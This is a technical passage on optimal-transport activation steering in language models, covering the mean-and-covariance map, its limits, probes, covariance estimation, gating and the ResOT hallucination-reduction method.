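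For other distributions, the closed-form map can fail completely to match the target. Suppose a source coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is a standard normal variable. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the map is the identity. The steered values are still all −1 or 1, and checking whether a value has size exactly 1 separates them from target values without error. No other map would work either, since a map can't turn two points into a continuous distribution. Optimal transport has to spread the probability at 1 over the positive half of the line and the probability at −1 over the negative half. The mean squared distance moved is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40, while Gelbrich's lower bound is 0.

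In high dimensions, the closed-form map can also leave a large distance between distributions with a milder mismatch. Ansari and Rüschendorf show that when two elliptical distributions have different radial profiles, the squared transport distance has a third term besides those for the means and covariances. This term generally has no closed formula, but they bound it tightly. Consider two clouds in 100 dimensions, each with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. One is Gaussian and the other is a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional extreme values. The closed-form map between them is again the identity, so it leaves the distance unchanged. By Ansari and Rüschendorf's figures, the squared transport distance is about 35, roughly a third of either cloud's total variance.

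As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, activations are never exactly Gaussian, because there are only countably many texts and a Gaussian is continuous. How far they are from a shared elliptical shape is an empirical question. In the plots in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, last-token activations from two small chat models look more like several groups than one smooth cloud. But the clustering algorithm that produced those groups would divide any data into groups, so I would treat them only as a hint.

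### Flat source clouds

The closed formula divides by the spread of the source activations, so it requires them to vary in every direction. An affine map can remove directions of variation but can't add them, because the rank of AΣ0Aᵀ (the number of independent directions in which the mapped activations vary) never exceeds the rank of Σ0. No affine map can therefore take a singular Σ0 to a full-rank Σ1. Yun and Zemel prove that an optimal matrix exists exactly when the source's rank is at least the target's. The problem is common in practice, since a covariance computed from d texts or fewer is always singular.

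Even when the ranks allow a solution, the solution may not be unique. Suppose the source varies only along the first of two coordinates and the target only along the second, each with mean zero and variance 1. Sending (x, 0) to (0, x) or to (0, −x) produces the target covariance at the same transport cost, but no positive semidefinite matrix produces it.

Software can hide this failure. If a program replaces the missing inverse of Σ0^(1/2) with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero variance, the formula gives A = 0 and maps every source activation to the target mean. Adding 0.000001 to every variance makes both covariances invertible, but A then shrinks the first coordinate a thousandfold and stretches the second a thousandfold. The source activations still end up at almost the same point, and a new activation 0.01 away from the source line lands 10 target standard deviations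 from the mean.

### Other ways of measuring distance

So far we have measured movement by Euclidean distance, which weights all coordinates equally. Suppose instead that we measure a displacement Δ by ΔᵀWΔ for some positive definite matrix W, so that movement in some directions counts for more. For every W, the mean shift remains optimal among maps that match the means. By Jensen's inequality, the average of any convex function of the displacement is at least the function's value at the average displacement, which is μ1 − μ0 for all such maps.

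The best covariance-matching map does depend on W. To find it, multiply the activations by W^(1/2), apply the closed formula to the transformed covariances, and undo the multiplication:

A_W = W^(−1/2) A′ W^(1/2),

where A′ is the formula's result for W^(1/2)Σ0W^(1/2) and W^(1/2)Σ1W^(1/2). With the numbers of the worked example, measuring each coordinate in units of the source's standard deviation sends the activation (1, 2) to (4.94, 5.37) instead of (4, 5). Both maps produce the target mean and covariance exactly. Anyone who standardises the coordinates before fitting the map is making this choice, perhaps without noticing. It makes no difference if both clouds stretch along the coordinate axes.

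Euclidean distance is a convenient default, but it doesn't measure how much the model's output changes. Suppose the model multiplies the steered activation by a matrix L to get a score for every possible next token. A displacement Δ changes those scores by LΔ, so two displacements of equal length can have very different effects. If LᵀL is invertible, setting W = LᵀL would minimise the average squared change in the scores. This is closer to what a user cares about, but not identical, because adding an equal amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. At earlier layers, the rest of the network processes the activation nonlinearly, so no single W captures the effect. "Least change" in these theorems therefore means least change to the activations, and showing that the text changes little would require a separate test.

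### Moving both classes

The optimality results also depend on moving only the source class. If both classes could move, they could meet somewhere in between, and the total movement would be smaller.

Let p be the source's share of all activations and D² the squared transport distance between the classes. Moving the source all the way costs pD² on average over both classes. If the source covers a distance a and the target a distance b to reach a common distribution, the cost is pa² + (1 − p)b², and the triangle inequality requires a + b ≥ D. The cheapest choice is a = (1 − p)D and b = pD, so the smaller class travels further, and the cost is

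p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D².

The two classes meet at their Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared distance to both. The source reaches it by moving a fraction 1 − p of the way along the optimal transport map, which for Gaussians means using the matrix pI + (1 − p)A. According to *Optimal Transportation and Alignment* (2025), the closed forms for the distance and barycentre of Gaussians have many uses, including style transfer in image generation.

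The calculation also works for non-Gaussian classes if the aim is only to give them a common mean and covariance. D² is then the squared distance between the means plus the squared Bures distance between the covariances. Dowson and Landau showed that the covariance part is itself a metric, so the triangle inequality still holds.

Moving both classes to their barycentre, instead of moving only the toxic class, multiplies the mean squared displacement by 1 − p, where p is the share of toxic texts. If one text in ten is toxic, the reduction is only a tenth, because the barycentre already lies close to the non-toxic class. If nine in ten are toxic, the mean squared displacement is ten times as large for one-way steering as for the barycentre. With equal shares, it is D²/2 for one-way steering and D²/4 for the barycentre, the same ratio as for the means alone. In the earlier one-coordinate example,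 the means differ by 3 and the standard deviations by 1, so D² is 9 + 1 = 10, and the two values are 5 and 2.5. But the barycentre has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.5, so half of the movement pushes non-toxic values towards the toxic ones.

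## Deciding whether to match the covariance as well as the mean

Shifting the mean is enough to prevent any linear classifier from distinguishing the classes, in the sense of affine guardedness. Matching the covariance as well can be worth the extra work when the activations are used by something more flexible than a linear classifier, such as the later layers of a language model, a neural network trained on the activations, or a search for similar texts.

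### Squares and products of coordinates

In the earlier one-coordinate example, toxic values are still spread twice as widely as non-toxic ones after the mean shift. Their squared distance from the common mean averages 4, compared with 1 for non-toxic values. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, the best cut-off on that distance classifies 66% of texts correctly.

Small differences in spread add up over many coordinates. If the standard deviation is only 10% larger for toxic activations than for non-toxic ones, a classifier can reach 52% accuracy using one coordinate and 75% using a hundred such independent coordinates.

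A quadratic predictor gives each activation the score hᵀBh + wᵀh + c, which is a weighted sum of its coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products, plus a constant. This is the same as a linear predictor on φ(h), the list of all those coordinates, squares and products, which has 296,064 entries when d = 768.

The guardedness theorem applies to φ(h) just as it does to h. If φ(h) has the same average in both classes, no quadratic predictor beats the best constant guess under squared loss, or under any other convex loss. If the averages differ, some quadratic predictor achieves a lower squared error than any constant. The average of φ(h) consists of the mean μ and the entries of

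E[hhᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ,

so it is equal in both classes exactly when the means and the covariances are equal. The mean-and-covariance map therefore defeats every quadratic predictor. A mean shift does so only if the covariances were equal to begin with. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove the general version, in which defeating polynomials of degree N requires equal moments up to order N.

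As in the linear case, the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. In the earlier example, a source coordinate is always −1 or 1 and the target is standard normal. The squared value is always 1 in the source and averages 1 in the target, so a linear regression on it does no better than a constant guess. But a cut-off just below 1 on the squared value labels every source value and 68% of target values correctly, for an accuracy of 84%. The fourth power averages 1 in the source and 3 in the target, so a predictor of degree four beats a constant guess even under squared loss. Ruling out every such difference requires matching the whole distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes training a projection towards that goal, using a distance between the classes that is zero only when their distributions are the same.

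Matching covariances can also create new differences in the higher moments. Quirke and Belrose gave each class in several image datasets its own affine map, chosen to give all the classes the same mean and covariance with the least average squared change. Simple feedforward networks generally learned more slowly from the edited images. Two more sophisticated architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the shape of the data: pixel values lie in a box, each class's map slants that box differently, and a flexible network can learn to recognise the resulting shape.

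Steering carries the same risk when someone trains a flexible classifier on the steered activations. The risk is smaller when a frozen language model processes them, because its later layers were not trained on steered activations.

### Neighbour bias

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) pointed out that activations can still cluster by class when no linear classifier can separate the classes. Singh and colleagues turn this into a number by comparing average squared distances. Let h and h′ be independent activations from the source class, and g an independent activation from the target class. The expected neighbour bias is

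| E‖h − g‖² − E‖h − h′‖² |.

Their Proposition 4.3 states that this is zero after the mean-and-covariance map, whatever the distributions. For the proof, note that the average squared distance between two independent vectors is the squared distance between their means plus both total variances. This gives

E‖h − h′‖² = 2 tr Σ0,
E‖h − g‖² = ‖μ1 − μ0‖² + tr Σ0 + tr Σ1,

and the bias is |‖μ1 − μ0‖² + tr Σ1 − tr Σ0|. The map makes the means equal and the covariances equal, so every term cancels.

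The cancellation uses only equal means and equal traces, so a much simpler map also achieves it:

h → μ1 + c(h − μ0), where c = √(tr Σ1 / tr Σ0).

This map stretches the whole source cloud by one factor around its mean. In the two-coordinate worked example, c is √(9.25/5), or about 1.36.

| Map | Neighbour bias | Source covariance afterwards | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25 | [[4, 0], [0, 1]] | 0 |
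| Mean shift | 4.25 | [[4, 0], [0, 1]] | 5 |
| Mean shift with one rescaling | 0 | [[7.4, 0], [0, 1.85]] | 5.65 |
| Mean-and-covariance map | 0 | [[4.25, 3], [3, 5]] | 7.25 |

The single rescaling brings the neighbour bias to zero with less movement, so Proposition 4.3 is a weak argument for matching the full covariance. However, the rescaling still leaves a mismatch in the second coordinate, which has a variance of 1.85 in the source and 5 in the target, and a quadratic predictor can exploit that difference.

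The measure can also be misleading. Suppose a single coordinate has variance 10 in the source and 1 in the target, and the means are 3 apart. The bias is then |9 + 1 − 10| = 0, even though a linear classifier can separate the classes. Matching the means raises the bias to 9, because source activations are then closer on average to target activations than to each other, and the absolute value counts that as bias too.

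An average over all pairs also does not describe local neighbourhoods. In the example where the source values are −1 and 1 and the target is normally distributed, the bias is zero, but every source activation's nearest neighbours are other source activations at distance zero. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also counted nearest neighbours directly in their experiment on biographies.

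### Covariance differences in language models

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much information about a concept remains once the class means are equal. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and applied LEACE. They then removed the two directions in which the class covariances differed most. After each step they trained a small neural network to recognise the concept and tested it on held-out texts. The table gives the network's average accuracy over the 13 models.

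| Concept | Always guessing the commoner class | After LEACE | After also removing two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety of a response | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |

A nonlinear classifier could clearly still find substantial differences after the means were matched. Removing two directions eliminated nearly all of its remaining advantage over guessing for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender. Covariance matching might do better than these figures suggest because it corrects the spread in every direction, or worse because it keeps the higher-moment differences that deleting a direction would remove.

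The averages hide large differences between models. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%, which is chance level, for sycophancy in Mistral-7B, but only from 83.7% to 82.1% for safety in Llama 3.2 3B. In four of the 13 models, the network could not detect sycophancy even after LEACE alone, leaving nothing for a covariance correction to remove. Single results are also noisy. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.6% when Avitan and colleagues removed the two directions. Removing directions cannot add information, so the network that scored 53.9% must have missed information that was present.

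### Two checks before choosing

Given this variation, it makes sense to test the activations at hand. One check uses the split of the transport cost into a mean part and a covariance part. The squared Bures distance divided by the total,

(Bures distance)² / (‖μ1 − μ0‖² + (Bures distance)²),

is the covariance's share of the movement. In the worked example it is 2.25/7.25, or 31%.

Sampling error inflates the covariance's share of the total squared distance. Suppose both classes have the same covariance, with 768 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and each sample contains 10,000 texts. The estimated squared Bures distance is then about 30, although the true value is 0. If the squared distance between the means is 50, the covariance appears to account for more than a third of the total.

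The squared Bures distance between two separate random groups from one class, each as large as the samples in the real comparison, measures the noise. The comparison should use this distance itself or divide it by the total transport cost between the real classes. Dividing by the transport cost between the two random groups would be misleading because their means are also nearly equal. In the Gaussian example, the covariance accounts for more than 99% of that cost. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* similarly reports a floor beside its transport costs, even with 4,000 points in only 16 dimensions.

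Even a Bures distance well above the noise may not matter much, because it measures absolute differences in spread. A direction with standard deviations of 100 and 101 in the two classes contributes 1 to the squared distance, and so does a direction with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A classifier can hardly detect the first difference but can easily detect the second.

A quadratic probe (a quadratic predictor trained to recognise the class) tests for detectable differences directly:

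1. Set some texts aside, and estimate the class means from the rest.
2. Add μ1 − μ0 to every source activation, including those set aside.
3. Train the probe on the first group and test it on the texts set aside.
4. Do the same with a linear probe, to see how much of the result comes from means that don't quite match on new texts.

A full quadratic probe has 296,065 coefficients for d = 768, which is more than the number of texts in many datasets. Keeping only the 50 directions of largest variance reduces this to 1,326 but may discard the directions in which the classes differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) instead builds the quadratic part from a few products of two linear scores. One product plus a linear part needs about 2,300 coefficients. On a task that required comparing tokens for agreement, such a probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, the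 probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

Lee and Kondor also show why a probe shouldn't be limited to a handpicked set of squares and products: what it can detect then depends on the choice of coordinates. In the worked example, after each coordinate is rescaled separately, a probe that uses only squares finds nothing, but one that includes the product of the two coordinates still finds a difference.

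If the quadratic probe does no better than the linear one and the Bures distance is near its noise level, a mean shift is the better choice, because matching the covariance would mostly add estimation error. If the quadratic probe succeeds, it is worth repeating the test after applying the full map, and adding more flexible classifiers to look for differences in higher moments. A single kind of classifier may miss these differences. On one dataset that Simai and colleagues used to test their erasure method, a four-layer network recognised the erased concept 52.9% of the time, close to the 50.1% from guessing, while a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

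A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, so the only way to tell whether matching the covariance helps is to compare the model's outputs under the map that matches only the mean with those under the map that matches both.

### Using covariances to choose steering directions

Covariances can also be useful when the steering method doesn't match them. A difference in means may include an accidental difference in topic or style between the two sets of texts, and the covariances can help to identify it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely each class scatters around the average of all the class means. It subtracts a multiple of the other classes' average scatter from the target class's scatter, and keeps the directions in which the result is largest. The steering vector is the target mean minus the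 average of the class means, projected onto those directions.

They tested this by drawing about 90% of the training examples from one topic. The steering score of the unprojected vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the projected vector scored 0.543 and a vector with the known topic direction removed scored 0.583. In the main experiments, the method beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks with each of three models. On AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts, prompting the model worked better than the method. The intervention adds a fixed direction to the activations, so these results aren't evidence that changing their covariance helps. The scatter also includes the distance of each class mean from the common centre, so the choice of directions doesn't depend on covariance alone.

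In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the covariances of activations from robots' successful and failed attempts. For each set they build a conceptor, a matrix that multiplies a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + α⁻²), where α is a setting. This keeps directions of high variance and shrinks the others. They combine the two conceptors to favour directions prominent in successes but not in failures. The average success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots.

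The combined matrix can shrink a direction that covariance matching would stretch. Suppose α = 1 and a direction has variance 4 in successes and 1 in failures. At full strength, the matrix multiplies that direction by 0.44, whereas covariance matching would stretch the failed attempts' activations by a factor of 2. If the variances are swapped, the matrix multiplies the direction by 0.17 and covariance matching multiplies it by 0.5. The matrix shrinks the direction in both cases, but shrinks it less when the variance is larger in successes.

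One can also choose a subspace first and match the covariance only there. *From Suppression to Repair* does this for a vision-language model, fitting the mean-and-covariance map to the activations' coordinates within the subspace. With 32 directions, for example, each covariance matrix would have only 528 distinct entries to estimate.

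## Estimating the covariances and applying the map

The formula requires exact means and covariances, but a user can only estimate them from a sample of texts. At d = 4,096, the size of Llama 2 7B's activations, a covariance has 8,390,656 distinct entries. A sample of 1,000 texts gives an estimate of rank at most 999, because subtracting the mean uses up one, so at least 3,097 directions appear to have no variance. If this happens in the source class, the formula fails, as it does for any flat source cloud. If it happens only in the target class, the formula still returns an answer, but A flattens the source activations onto at most 999 directions and discards whatever the model had encoded in the rest.

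### How many texts a covariance needs

Having more texts than coordinates makes the estimated covariance invertible but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Suppose activations have 768 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1. In a covariance estimated from 1,000 texts, the estimated variance is as low as 0.015 in some directions and as high as 3.5 in others. If the target covariance is exactly the identity, the map should leave every direction unchanged, but it would stretch one direction about eightfold. This error would show up only on held-out texts, because the map is fitted to the sample covariance of the fitting texts and makes them match the target perfectly.

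If both classes have the same covariance, any reshaping is noise. When n, the number of texts per class, is much larger than d, the estimated A differs from the identity by about half the difference between the two estimated covariances. Each of the d² entries of that difference has a variance of about 2/n, so the noise moves a source activation by an average squared distance of about d²/(2n), which is a share d/(2n) of the class's total variance of d. A mean shift estimated from the same texts has an average squared error of 2d/n, which is a share 2/n of the total variance, regardless of d.

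| Coordinates | Distinct covariance entries | Texts per class for a 1% error, full map | Texts per class for a 1% error, mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 528 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 768 | 295,296 | 38,400 | 200 |
| 4,096 | 8,390,656 | 204,800 | 200 |

By this measure, Gaussian activations need the most texts when their variance is equal in every direction. Activations that vary mostly along a few directions need fewer texts, but heavy tails increase the number needed.

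In *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari prove a bound that covers unequal covariances. Write r0 and r1 for the effective ranks of the two covariances, where the effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. With n texts per class, the average distance between where the estimated map and the true map send a source activation is, with high probability, at most a constant times

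√(r0/n) · √r0 or √(r1/n) · √r0, whichever is larger,

apart from terms that set the confidence level. The theorem requires at least d source texts, distributions without heavy tails, and variances that stay between two fixed positive limits in every direction.

They describe the rate as dimension-free, which is true of the exponent because quadrupling n halves the error for any d. But the error still grows with d. If the variances stay between fixed limits, the effective rank is proportional to d, so the bound grows like d/√n, and doubling the number of coordinates requires four times as many texts. Users can't calculate how many texts they need from the theorem, because it leaves the constant unspecified. But it shows how much the restriction to affine maps helps. For general transport maps, the best rate that Flamary and colleagues cite is n^(−1/d), at which halving the error with 768 coordinates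 would take 2^768 times as much data.

They also tested the estimate on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with motion-blurred digits as the target. The estimated map was poor when they had fewer images than pixels, even after they added a small multiple of the identity to each covariance. With about 1,000 or more images per side, the error fell at the predicted rate. A version that assumed the map was the same blur at every pixel did well with 10 images. Activations have no such spatial layout to exploit, so a user has to reduce the number of unknowns another way.

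### Fewer dimensions, shrinkage and small subspaces

For their experiment on biographies, Singh and colleagues cut Llama 2's activations from 4,096 coordinates to 768 using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance. This leaves about one twenty-eighth as many covariance entries to estimate. A classifier can work on the 768 coordinates alone, but a language model needs all 4,096 to continue. If the columns of U are the k directions kept, the steered activation is

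h + U(T(Uᵀh) − Uᵀh),

which changes the activation within the chosen directions and leaves everything else as it was. As with the quadratic probe, keeping the directions of largest variance may lose those in which the classes differ.

Shrinkage keeps all the directions but makes the estimate more cautious. It replaces an estimated covariance Σ with

(1 − ρ)Σ + ρ (tr Σ / d) I,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. This leaves the total variance unchanged and pulls the variance in each direction towards the average. In the example with 768 coordinates and 1,000 texts, ρ = 0.05 raises the lowest variance from 0.015 to 0.065, which cuts the spurious stretch from about eightfold to fourfold. Adding 0.000001 to each variance, the default in the Python library described earlier, would have almost no effect here. It makes a matrix invertible without making it a better estimate.

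Shrinkage also removes real differences between the classes. If the source has 1% of the average variance in some direction and the target has 4%, with the same average variance in both classes, the correct stretch in that direction is 2, but shrinkage with ρ = 0.05 reduces it to 1.22. At ρ = 1 both covariances become multiples of the identity, and the map becomes the mean shift with a single rescaling that was enough to remove the expected neighbour bias. Intermediate values of ρ give maps between that simple map and the full one, and the natural way to choose ρ is with held-out texts.

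Some affine methods avoid estimating a covariance for each class. Gaintseva and colleagues compute a single covariance over all prompts, once per model. On Llama 2 7B, their results changed little beyond 5,000 prompts, though they used 50,000 in the main experiments. 5,000 is far below the numbers in the table, but it may not be enough for the mean-and-covariance map, because their map needs only the pooled covariance and the directions associated with two concepts, not the difference between two large covariances. Their code updates the estimate batch by batch, so the user doesn't have to store the activations. Processing 50,000 prompts took under 30 minutes for a 14-billion-parameter model.

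Working in a few well-chosen directions saves the most data. With 32 directions, 1,600 texts per class are enough by the measure above, but finding directions that matter is difficult.

### ResOT: the map in a small subspace

*From Suppression to Repair*, by Zhao, Dong and colleagues, presents ResOT, a method for reducing object hallucination, in which a vision-language model describes objects that aren't in the picture. ResOT combines the mean-and-covariance map with a small subspace, shrinkage, a gate and partial strength.

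They began with 5,000 images, each with a faithful caption and a caption in which GPT-3.5 had introduced hallucinations. They ran each image through the model with each of its captions and recorded the activation at the last token. Activations from the hallucinated captions form the source class, and those from the faithful captions form the target class. 5,000 texts per class would be just enough to invert the covariance of all 4,096 coordinates, and on equal-variance Gaussian data, estimation error could make the resulting map stretch a direction about tenfold.

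To choose the subspace, they found the leading directions of the hallucinated activations and of the faithful ones. They removed the part of the hallucinated directions that lay in the span of the faithful ones, and kept the strongest directions of what remained. The edit therefore never changes activations along the main directions of the faithful ones. Within this subspace, they estimated both means and covariances, applied shrinkage with ρ = 0.05, and computed the usual closed-form map.

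While the model writes a caption, ResOT edits the activation at the current last token in layers 16 to 31. It multiplies the correction T(z) − z, where z holds the activation's coordinates in the subspace, by a global strength and by a gate value between 0 and 1. It also caps the correction's length at the 95th percentile of the lengths found on the hallucinated captions, because an affine map can produce a very large change in an activation far from the source mean. Zhao and colleagues chose the number of directions and the strength using 500 of the 5,000 pairs, then refitted the maps on all 5,000.

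ResOT made three models with 7-billion-parameter language components less likely to mention absent objects when captioning 500 images. The share of captions with this error fell from 51.4% to 29.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 56.8% to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl2, and from 46.2% to 39.8% for InstructBLIP. Accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object was present rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. On four broader benchmarks, ResOT improved 9 of the 12 scores, left one unchanged and slightly lowered two.

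Some of the improvement for LLaVA-1.5 may come from less detailed captions. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated its captions more accurate (6.77 against 5.72 out of 10) but less detailed (5.81 against 6.09). The calibration and test images both came from COCO, so the caption results don't show how well the maps work on other kinds of images.

The ablations on LLaVA-1.5 test the choice of subspace separately from the choice of map. In the table, BLEU-1 measures how many of a caption's words also occur in reference captions, and MME is a benchmark of perception and reasoning. Nullu is an earlier method that suppresses directions associated with hallucination.

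| Subspace | Operation | Captions with an absent object | BLEU-1 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Mean and covariance | 51.6% | 0.175 | 1,787 |
| Nullu-style | Mean and covariance | 42.4% | 0.168 | 1,765 |
| Residual | Suppression | 37.8% | 0.190 | 1,785 |
| Residual | Mean shift | 32.0% | 0.214 | 1,798 |
| Residual | Mean and covariance | 29.2% | 0.227 | 1,814 |
| Residual | Mean and covariance, gated | 29.2% | 0.233 | 1,819 |

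Matching the covariance beat a mean shift in the same subspace on all three measures, but the mean shift alone achieved 87% of the reduction in hallucination. The remaining 2.8 percentage points amount to 14 captions out of 500, about one standard error if the two results came from independent samples. Both results use the same images, so the comparison is probably more precise than that, but Zhao and colleagues give no interval for the difference. The choice of subspace mattered much more, because the same kind of map did nothing useful in a random subspace.

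With only 50 caption pairs, ResOT did better than Nullu on all three measures, and its results varied less from trial to trial as the number of pairs grew. By the earlier calculation, 50 texts per class in 32 directions would leave a covariance error of roughly a third of the total variance. But the mean shift produces most of the effect and can be estimated from few texts, so the good result with 50 pairs is little evidence of how well they determine the covariance. All three measures got worse with more than 32 directions, as one would expect if the extra directions add mostly noise, though they may also disturb something the model needs.

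### Choosing which activations to move

The steering theorems define the map using each text's true class, so they assume a perfect gate. In practice, the gate has to predict the class and can be wrong. During generation, an unfinished sentence may not yet belong to either class.

One way to choose which activations to steer is to train a classifier. For gender in biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a neural network with 128 hidden units that classified 96.8% of held-out texts correctly. For toxicity, they instead steered any activation closer to the source mean than to the target mean, and they report that this controlled generation better than classifiers did.

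The nearer-mean gate is itself a linear classifier. Expanding ‖h − μ0‖² < ‖h − μ1‖² cancels the term ‖h‖² on both sides and leaves

(μ1 − μ0)ᵀh < (‖μ1‖² − ‖μ0‖²)/2.

The gate computes one weighted sum and compares it with a fixed threshold. It needs no training beyond estimating the two means, but it ignores the covariances. In the two-coordinate worked example, where μ0 = (1, 0) and μ1 = (3, 1), the gate steers if 2h₁ + h₂ < 4.5. If both classes are Gaussian, it correctly steers 73% of source activations but wrongly steers 33% of target activations.

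For the mean shift, the effect of such errors is easy to work out exactly. Let p be the share of source activations that the gate selects and q the share of target activations. The source mean moves by p(μ1 − μ0) and the target mean by q(μ1 − μ0), so the gap that remains between the class means is

(1 − p + q)(μ1 − μ0).

The classes are linearly guarded only if p − q = 1, which requires a perfect gate. With classes of equal size, a gate that is right 96.8% of the time leaves 6.4% of the gap. The nearer-mean gate in the worked example leaves 61%.

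The effect of the mean-and-covariance map also depends on which activations the gate misses, because the map moves different activations by different amounts. In the worked example, the source mean ends at (2.42, 0.33) and the target mean at (3.49, 0.96), still 56% as far apart as before. The covariances don't match either. Moving every activation would avoid missing source activations, but it would also change the target class. In the toxicity experiment of Singh and colleagues, moving every activation made ordinary text much harder for the model to predict.

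ResOT's gate fits a Gaussian to each class and computes the ratio of the activation's likelihoods under the two. This ratio takes the covariances into account, so the boundary between the classes is generally curved. If the covariances are equal, the boundary is flat, and if the variance is also the same in every direction, the boundary is the same as the nearer-mean rule's. ResOT divides the logarithm of the ratio by the number of directions k, then applies the logistic function to get a value between 0 and 1.

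The two gates behave differently near a boundary. In the worked example, the nearer-mean gate steers (1, 2) to (4, 5) but leaves (1.3, 2) in place, so two neighbouring activations end up about 4 units apart. ResOT's gate gives them values of 0.51 and 0.47, so both move about halfway. But dividing by k also pulls the gate value towards 0.5 when the evidence is clear. With 32 directions, odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the source class give a gate value of only 0.56, so the gate value is not the probability that the activation belongs to the source class.

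Classifiers can also give a gradual gate. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a logistic regression at each layer and use its output as the share of the correction to apply to each token. They reduce the dimension first, because a linear classifier with more coordinates than texts can separate its training data perfectly by fitting noise. They also distinguish the target class from a control set of texts that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, the same texts can serve as both. If the target is narrow, such as a set of refusals, they use a broad control set so that the gate doesn't apply the correction to every harmless request.

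### Partial strength

A user who finds the full map too disruptive can apply a fraction α of it:

(1 − α)h + αT(h).

This is still an affine map, with the matrix (1 − α)I + αA. The mean moves a fraction α of the way from μ0 to μ1. Along a direction that A only scales, the standard deviation changes from σ0 to (1 − α)σ0 + ασ1, so the variance is quadratic in α. In the one-coordinate example, where the standard deviations are 2 and 1, half strength gives a standard deviation of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, while the average of the two variances is 2.5. With the two-coordinate matrices, half strength gives the covariance [[4.06, 1.38], [1.38, 2.5]], while the average of the source and target covariances is [[4.13, 1.5], [1.5, 3]].

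The same distinction applies to shrinkage. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) shows that the usual method of blending the covariance with the identity matrix averages variances, while moving part of the way along a Gaussian transport map averages standard deviations.

Applying the map at half strength to every activation also differs from applying it at full strength to half of them. In the one-coordinate example, both bring the source mean to 3.5. But if a gate picks half the activations at random, the result is a mixture of two clouds, centred on 5 and 2, with a variance of 4.75, which is larger than the variance of either class.

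*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) presents a strength bounded between 0 and 1 as an advantage of transport maps, because the number has a clear meaning. Users of steering vectors often set the strength above 1, which for a mean shift only moves the activations further in the same direction. With the mean-and-covariance map, a strength above 1 can do more damage. In the one-coordinate example, A is 0.5, so at α = 2 the multiplier 1 − α + αA is zero and every source activation lands on the same value, −1. At α = 3 the map reverses the order of the values.

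Raising the strength can hurt performance even below 1. In ResOT with 32 directions, hallucination generally fell as the strength rose, but the MME score peaked at 0.8. If the strength depends on the activation, as it does with a gradual gate, the combined map is no longer affine, so the formulas for the resulting mean and covariance don't apply.

### Fitting on last tokens, steering at every token

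Singh and colleagues fitted their toxicity maps to the last token of each complete comment, then applied them at every step of generation. They suggest this mismatch as one possible reason their method fell short of the best detoxification methods. Activations in the middle of a sentence are computed from less text, and the model uses them to predict a different kind of token, so their mean and covariance may differ from those at the end of a comment, whether or not the text is toxic.

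The mean shift is less sensitive to this than the full map. Suppose mid-sentence activations differ from those at the end by the same vector c in both classes. The difference in means is unchanged, so the mean shift still sends the source mean to the correct point, μ1 + c. The full map sends it to μ1 + Ac. In the worked example with c = (0, 2), the correct point is (3, 3), but the full map sends the source mean to (4, 5).

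ResOT has the same mismatch because it fits the maps to complete captions and applies them to partial ones. Zhao and colleagues list this among its limitations. Xenos and colleagues average the activations over all tokens of a prompt before computing their steering vector. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also average over tokens to train their gate, explaining that individual tokens are unlabelled and that a harmful sentence may begin with harmless words.

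Averaging activations over the tokens of each text suits a mean shift but may not suit a covariance, because it removes much of the variation between tokens within a text and keeps the variation between texts, while the map will act on single tokens. Recording activations at random positions in the training texts, and giving each position the label of its text, would better match how the map is used. The labels would be noisier, and several positions from one text would provide less information than the same number from separate texts, because neighbouring activations are similar.

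### Steering at several layers

Maps at different layers interact because steering at one layer changes the input to the next. Suppose a user fits separate maps at two layers on the unsteered model, the activations have the same statistics at both layers, and the model passes the first edit on unchanged. The first map moves the source mean to μ1, where it should stay, but an ungated second map then moves it to μ1 + A(μ1 − μ0). In the worked example, the mean ends up at (5.5, 4) instead of (3, 1).

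A gate can limit the overshoot. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that an activation already pushed out of the source region gets a lower gate value at later layers, even though they train the gates on unsteered activations. Another remedy is to fit the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already switched on. *LinEAS* (2025) instead trains simple maps at all layers together, so that each map is adjusted for the effects of the others. It uses gradient descent instead of the closed formula.

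Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by steering only the last layer. No layer comes after it, so the change can affect later tokens only through the words the model generates.

### Running cost

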